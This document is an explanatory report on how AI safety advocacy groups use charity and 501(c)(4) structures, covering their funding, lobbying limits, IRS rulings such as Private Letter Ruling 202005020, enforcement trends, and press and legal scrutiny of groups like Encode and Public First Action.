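The distinction between a (c)(3) and a (c)(4) matters for a loan that Humans First received from the Center for AI Safety and had not repaid by the summer of 2026. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. The loan raises few problems if the Center lent the money to another charity for charitable work, but if it lent the money to a (c)(4), it should have done so on market terms and barred its use for election work.

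### Public First Action and its political committees

Public First Action is a (c)(4) that is heavily involved in elections. It is tied to three political action committees (PACs): one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one supports both. It had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Carson co-founded it and is also ARI's president. Holding both positions doesn't by itself make the two organizations related for Form 990 purposes, or make ARI's charity Public First Action's charity.

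A (c)(4) that gives to super PACs has to make sure political spending doesn't become its primary purpose. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed on at least $5.5 million without naming the donors. That would be about 7 percent of $80 million, but the $5.5 million is a minimum and the two figures come from different dates. The group's Form 990 for 2026 will give a better idea of the share.

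*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI money in the midterm elections, reports that the AI company Anthropic gave the group $40 million. The Democrats who won with the network's backing included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and ran for Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so we can't tell from the results how much the money helped.

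### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy did nearly everything a (c)(4) is allowed to do, on a small budget. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, most of whom left soon after it made its first professional hires that winter. It had ten staff by January 2025 but averaged about six over its life, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe.

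Its main proposal was a federal law requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI models, with a government office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. By May 2025 the center had held 406 congressional meetings, mostly with staff, and 20 events. At one event, student teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill.

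Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, though none of the bills passed. The center endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have funded ways to check who buys synthetic DNA. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress who promised to work on AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later sent AI companies a letter about their security commitments that echoed some of the center's wording.

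A charity could have done a good part of this, but not the two candidate endorsements. With a budget of $1.6 million and a 501(h) election, it could have spent $230,000 a year on lobbying. The center spent roughly $149,000 per employee on pay and health insurance, so two lobbyists would have cost about $298,000 if all their time had counted as lobbying. But many of their meetings were general introductions to the risks of AI, which don't count. With careful records, a charity might have stayed within its limit in most years.

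The center's money ran out quickly. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe hired people as fast as he could find them. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. By May the center had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were among those that had turned it down or not responded.

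The (c)(4) form hurt the center in two ways. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a previous funder, announced that it would limit its grants to (c)(4)s. A private donor had also pledged money to the center's planned partner charity, but the IRS had indefinitely delayed recognizing it. Unlike a (c)(4), a new charity must normally apply to the IRS for recognition, and cautious donors may wait for the answer. If the center had formed the charity in 2024, when money was easy to raise, it might have received the pledged money in time.

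Its staff mostly gave other reasons for the closure. Green-Lowe thought the center's reputation among AI safety funders had "quietly plummeted" and that their low opinion of it was mistaken. None of the funders gave him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor investment.

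A former colleague was more critical of the center itself, saying it had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The colleague also blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. The funders feared that a weak group would use up congressional staffers' limited time or make AI safety partisan, and their own staff had more experience of research than of politics. After talking to people who knew the funders, the colleague came to give more weight to the center's own mistakes.

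The legal form can't explain the sudden fall in funding, because the center had been a (c)(4) in 2024 too. The funders' view of the center changed, and perhaps their view of political work in general. But being a (c)(4) did leave it with fewer alternatives once its usual donors withdrew.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. A small reserve lets it review important federal bills in confidence and support a grassroots network. The center estimates it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart fully. One of its co-founders now guides the AI Policy Network's legislative strategy.

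### Advocacy by charities and by groups of uncertain form

Donors describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research and PauseAI US as charities that do advocacy. None is known to have a paired (c)(4). PauseAI US has local groups that meet with legislators and ask the public to contact legislators too, so if it is a charity, it has to track its lobbying closely.

PauseAI US wants a global treaty against building AI more capable than people until it is safe. A treaty doesn't count as legislation until negotiations begin, so before then a charity can urge the public to demand one without using any of its lobbying allowance.

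The Alliance for Secure AI, led by former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser, may not belong with these charities. An organization called The Alliance for Secure AI Action filed a federal lobbying report in 2026, which suggests that the two are a pair, but neither the name nor the filing establishes the tax status of either organization.

Encode could be a (c)(4) whose foundation grants came with expenditure responsibility, or a (c)(3) and (c)(4) pair that uses one name. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, in January 2026, which a charity may not do. But Encode also lists several private foundations among its supporters, and foundations can fund a charity much more easily than a (c)(4). Encode's Form 990 or the legal name on the campaign check would help show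 which arrangement it uses.

The Secure AI Project is also hard to classify. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, leads the group, which promotes AI safety bills in state legislatures. In early January 2026, it and Encode hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other. Together they had spent nearly $50,000 at the firm by mid-March, according to the Washington Examiner. The project doesn't publish its donors' names, but that doesn't indicate its tax status.

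### How much the legal form explains

The (c)(4) form most clearly affects what a group can do in elections. The Center for AI Policy could endorse candidates and Public First Action can finance super PACs only because neither is a charity. The form matters less for meetings with Congress, many of which a charity could also hold, and it doesn't determine how much influence a group has. The two groups had the same tax status, but Public First Action raised about 50 times the Center for AI Policy's annual budget.

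The form affects fundraising more unevenly. The AI Policy Institute's large grant and the Center for AI Policy's stranded pledge both suggest that having a charity helps, but ARI also got institutional money for its (c)(4) work. Some donors say that charities that warn openly about human extinction struggle to raise money from large funders. If they are right, adding a charity would have solved only part of the Center for AI Policy's problem, because many funders would still have objected to its message or to political work.

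State legislation offers the best evidence that an advocacy group's strategy can matter more than its legal form. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It then sponsored SB 53, a less ambitious bill that makes AI companies disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks, and Newsom signed it. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that the first bill's defeat had made the second possible. Nothing suggests that a change in Encode's tax status explains the different outcomes.

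Revanur also credits a change of method. Encode began as a network of student volunteers but struggled to turn their energy into results. It now brings together groups with their own reasons to regulate AI, such as Hollywood actors, conservative family organizations, and parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths. Either a charity or a (c)(4) could assemble that coalition.

Where a group lobbies also affects its results. The Center for AI Policy concentrated on Congress, which passed few laws of any kind in those years and did not enact the group's audit proposal. Encode worked at both the federal and state levels, and in 2026 it helped pass an Illinois law that requires outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices.

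## How a pair fails and who checks it

Most of the evidence that a pair is operating lawfully is in timesheets, invoices and minutes that outsiders never see. They can therefore fail to notice for years that the charity is paying the (c)(4)'s costs, or suspect wrongdoing by a pair whose books are in order.

### What goes wrong, and what it costs

A charity can subsidize its (c)(4) without anyone deciding to. The clearest sign is a debt owed by the (c)(4) that grows every year on the charity's balance sheet. Another is a monthly bill to the (c)(4) that stays the same when its workload doubles during the legislative session. If the (c)(4) only lobbies, the subsidy generally counts as the charity's lobbying. Suppose a charity that has made the 501(h) election has a $2 million budget and has already used its full $250,000 lobbying allowance. If the IRS then finds that it undercharged such a (c)(4)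 by $65,000, the charity owes a 25 percent tax on that amount, or $16,250. A charity that hasn't made the election generally owes a tax of 5 percent of its lobbying spending for the year if it loses its exemption for lobbying too much.

A failure is much more expensive if the (c)(4) turns out to be the charity's agent. The signs are a (c)(4) board that never votes on anything important, and charity officers who choose which bills the (c)(4) works on and sign its contracts in the charity's name. The charity is then responsible for everything the (c)(4) does, including work the (c)(4) funded with its own money. The institute that kept $500,000 of lobbying and moved $1.3 million to a (c)(4) would again have $1.8 million of lobbying, with a $200,000 tax bill and its exemption at risk if this continued. However, the IRS would find agency hard to prove. Thomas and Kindell read the Supreme Court's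 cases as requiring an agency relationship to be unambiguous. In *Commissioner v. Bollinger* (1988), for example, the Court found an agency relationship where a written agreement created it and the corporation told everyone it dealt with that it was an agent.

The charity can also be held liable for the (c)(4)'s debts. If the (c)(4) orders $300,000 of advertising and runs out of money, the advertising firm may sue the charity, arguing that the (c)(4) signed as the charity's agent or that the two were never separate in practice. State courts decide such claims under their own rules, so a charity could win its dispute with the IRS and still lose to the advertising firm. The courts usually look for mixed bank accounts, ignored formalities or some unfairness to the creditor.

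The public may also be unable to tell the two organizations apart. Press reports that attribute the (c)(4)'s endorsements to the charity are a warning sign, though reporters make that mistake about careful pairs too. An endorsement that went out through the charity's own publications or events is more serious, because the charity has then arguably made the endorsement itself.

For a pair that only lobbies, such confusion may add some lobbying to the charity's total, but an endorsement can end the charity's exemption. Section 4955 of the tax code also taxes a charity's political spending at 10 percent, and adds another 100 percent if the charity doesn't correct it. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) warns that the IRS can revoke an exemption retroactively, and that donors might have to amend old returns.

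### Private Letter Ruling 202005020

*Operation of PAC by Nonprofit's Sub Is Campaign Intervention* (2020), an IRS ruling better known as Private Letter Ruling 202005020, unsettled lawyers in this field more than any other ruling. It concerned a charity that ran a health care system and owned a for-profit company. The company planned to set up a political action committee (PAC) that would ask employees across the system for donations and spend the money on candidates. The charity asked the IRS to confirm that none of this would count as its own campaign activity.

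The plan was careful to keep the organizations separate. The company and the PAC would have their own bank accounts, books, letterheads and web addresses. The charity's board would bar itself from any involvement in the PAC. Employees would record their time, and the company would reimburse the charity's direct costs plus 20 percent for overhead and pay market value for a list of employees to solicit.

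The IRS ruled against the charity on every question, starting with the list. The charity would compile and update the list solely to help the PAC raise money, sorting employees by how often election law allowed the PAC to ask them for money. The IRS contrasted this with a museum that rents its hall to anyone, including a candidate.

The IRS then noted that neither the company nor the PAC had any employees who didn't also work for the charity. The charity had amended its services agreement to say that its staff became the company's employees while doing the company's work, but the IRS gave this little weight because, under the same agreement, the charity still supplied the services and was responsible for their performance. The agreement also didn't exclude work that a charity may not do. Charity employees would raise campaign money in the charity's offices during business hours, which the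 IRS considered "inseparable from Taxpayer's own operations".

Full reimbursement didn't make the arrangement permissible, because the ban on campaign intervention covers a charity's actions as well as its spending. The IRS also held that the services agreement would cause the charity to operate for private interests, since raising money for a PAC furthers no charitable purpose.

Foley & Lardner's *IRS Rules that PAC Sponsored by a For-Profit Subsidiary* (2020) objects that the IRS cited neither *Moline Properties*, the basis for treating a subsidiary as separate, nor *Regan*. The objection is strongest against the first holding, that the company's operation of the PAC would itself be campaign intervention by the charity. It is weaker against the second, on the list and the staff. *Moline* protects a charity from responsibility for its subsidiary's acts, but the charity's own employees would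 have been doing this work. Thomas and Kindell similarly wrote twenty years earlier that a (c)(4) subsidiary's election work does not count as the charity's unless the (c)(4) uses the charity's resources.

In an earlier ruling on similar facts, Private Letter Ruling 201127013, another health care charity controlled a (c)(4) that ran two PACs but kept its exemption. Most of the (c)(4)'s directors were officers, directors or employees of the charity or its related organizations, and the cost-sharing agreement seemed similar, according to National Law Review's *Restructuring Governance and Operations May Reduce Risks*. The article suggests that the outcomes differed because of the later charity's total control of its subsidiary, the subsidiary's lack of its own staff, and the custom list. According to JD Supra's *IRS Issues Liberal Ruling*, employees in the 2011 case could use the charity's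 payroll deduction plan to give to any political organization, so the plan didn't favor the (c)(4)'s PACs.

Neither ruling settles the law. In a private letter ruling, the IRS answers one taxpayer's question using facts that the taxpayer supplies and the IRS hasn't verified, and the tax code forbids anyone else to cite the ruling as precedent. Venable's *IRS Private Letter Ruling on Nonprofit and PAC Raises Concerns* (2020) notes that such a ruling is binding only for the taxpayer that requested it. The 2020 plan was only a proposal, so no one lost an exemption because of the ruling.

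The 2020 ruling changes little for an AI safety pair that only lobbies. If the (c)(4) endorses candidates, the ruling supports the cautious view that the charity's employees should stay out of election work, even if the (c)(4) pays for every hour of it. National Law Review recommends that the (c)(4) hire its own staff or outside contractors for election work and have at least one director with no ties to the charity.

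### How often the IRS looks

The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* lists 889 examinations of returns in the main Form 990 series in fiscal year 2025. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, or roughly 1,700 for every one examined. The IRS also examined 188 Forms 4720, which report excise taxes, including the tax on excess lobbying. It doesn't count pairs separately. The number of examinations whose outcome depended on a cost-sharing agreement is unknown, but it can't be large.

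IRS examinations rarely end in revocation of an exemption. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, counts 44 revocations after examination in fiscal year 2025. Another 56,932 organizations lost their exemptions automatically because they had not filed returns for three years. A small pair has to file two returns, so missed filings are probably a greater risk to it than an audit.

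The 889 examinations were 33 percent more than the year before, an increase the inspector general attributes to the IRS hiring more examiners. Fox Rothschild calls the rise "shocking" and connects it to the Trump administration's stated interest in exempt organizations, but the fiscal year began in October 2024, almost four months before the administration took office. The rise also started from a very low base, since Fox Rothschild's percentages imply that the IRS examined about three times as many of these returns in 2016.

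The extra capacity may not last. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the division that oversees exempt organizations lost 723 employees, about 32 percent of its staff. Its compliance checks, lighter reviews of particular items on a return, fell from 13,349 in 2021 to 4,622 in 2025, and TIGTA reports that four employees remain to handle the checks still open. The accounting firm EY (2026) expects the division to rely more on data analytics to choose which returns to examine. That could affect pairs, because a computer can easily spot a charity that lists its (c)(4) as related when the (c)(4) answers "no" to the same question.

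### What state attorneys general can do

State attorneys general oversee charitable assets and have remedies the IRS lacks. The IRS can tax a charity or revoke its exemption. An attorney general can generally demand a charity's records and sue to recover misspent money, remove directors or, in serious cases, dissolve the organization. If a charity has subsidized its (c)(4), the attorney general may want the money returned.

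In 2020 the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued the National Rifle Association, a (c)(4), and its charitable foundation, alleging that the foundation had put the association's interests ahead of its own, partly through multimillion-dollar loans. The parties settled in 2024, and the foundation accepted new safeguards on its dealings with the association. New York's attorney general had earlier sued over the Donald J. Trump Foundation, which let Trump's 2016 campaign direct the use of money from a charity fundraiser. In 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million.

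### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The larger change in federal enforcement since 2025 has been in which organizations draw scrutiny. In September 2025, President Trump issued a national security memorandum directing agencies, including the IRS, to target the finances of "Antifa" and domestic terrorism. In December, Attorney General Pam Bondi told law enforcement to trace the funders of such groups and pursue tax crimes. In August 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking the exemptions of left-leaning organizations, including the Open Society Foundations, and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

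Senators described this sequence in a September letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and demanded the blueprint. They pointed out that federal law makes it a crime for senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. IRS head Frank Bisignano had testified earlier that year that the president's statements about his opponents had "no influence" on the agency.

On November 17 the New York Times reported that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown. The memo the Times saw did not name the subjects or give their current status, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

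None of these accounts mentions an AI safety group. But several such groups take money from donors who also support Democrats, and their critics in the press already describe them as part of the left. Good financial records make a politically motivated audit much easier to get through, though they can't prevent one.

### Scrutiny of AI safety groups

So far, reporters and one company's lawyers have examined these groups more visibly than any tax authority has. NBC News reported that in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode.

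Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and formerly of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied that Musk did not fund Encode. He also said that the subpoena had asked for his private messages about SB 53, the California AI bill that Encode sponsored, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters. Kwon replied publicly that OpenAI had not opposed the bill, but gave no evidence that Musk had funded Encode. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that was also subpoenaed, denied taking Musk's money.

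A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't prove anything about the recipient. OpenAI's subpoena concerned influence over a lawsuit and a public debate, and didn't accuse Encode of breaking tax law. Still, it showed that pairs are vulnerable to legal demands for private information. A (c)(4) can leave its donors' names out of public filings, but a court may still order it to reveal them. If the (c)(4) shares staff and email accounts with a charity, a demand addressed to one can easily reach the other's records.

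In April 2026, the Washington Examiner made a different charge, that Encode and the Secure AI Project were running "coordinated campaigns" in Republican states with support from the left. Its evidence was mostly public records. The two groups shared lobbyists in Nebraska and apparently in Tennessee, and legislators in Nebraska and Utah introduced similar bills within days of a lobbying registration or a campaign gift. In Utah, Encode paid for a poll and used the results in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives.

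Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that it supports legislators of both parties and that much of the legislators' interest comes from public demand for safeguards. The records suggest coordination, but two nonprofits may lawfully hire the same lobbyists to promote the same bill. The text messages would be grassroots lobbying, which even a charity may do within its limit. Only the $10,000 campaign gift could have broken tax law, and only if Encode had made it as a charity.

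*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the same newspaper in September, reported that allies of Anthropic back organizations warning about AI. A shared funder may give readers a reason to doubt a group's independence, but it doesn't make two groups related for tax purposes unless the funder also controls them.

People sympathetic to AI safety have also complained about undisclosed donors. Transformer criticized Public First Action, the (c)(4) that finances super PACs, for hiding the sources of at least $5.5 million while campaigning for transparency at AI companies. Anthropic had barred the group from using its disclosed $20 million gift to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million had to come from other donors. Leading the Future, the rival super PAC backed by OpenAI's president, disclosed its donors, though it also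 funded a (c)(4) that didn't. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, who had openly given $500,000 to one of its PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

Cohen's description is accurate, which is partly why critics want to change the law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors before the midterms, including money from Anthropic. It calls for stronger disclosure rules and an end to unlimited election spending. These objections are to lawful influence, so they would apply equally to a perfectly run pair.

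### Is the separation real?

A pair can look like a formality. The same person may run two organizations with nearly the same name from one desk, and change roles by switching email accounts. Because money is interchangeable, a controlled grant from the charity for research can leave the (c)(4) with more to spend on lobbying, and the taxpayers who subsidized the charity have arguably helped pay for that lobbying.

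The usual reply is that the law does not require the two groups to be independent. In *Regan*, the Supreme Court was satisfied with separate incorporation and adequate records. On this view, a shared president is an intended part of the system, and what matters is who paid for the president's time.

That reply is convincing for lobbying, because donors to the (c)(4) give up a deduction, and a (c)(4) that can't raise its own money can't lobby much, however closely the charity controls it. Critics who find this too generous disagree with Congress and the Supreme Court. The reply is weaker for election work, because keeping the money separate doesn't change who did the work.

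The critics' better argument is that outsiders can't tell whether a pair divides its costs honestly. The defense depends entirely on records that the IRS seldom examines and donors rarely see. Pairs could fix much of this by publishing their cost-sharing agreements and what the (c)(4) paid under them each year. The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts already provide some of this information.
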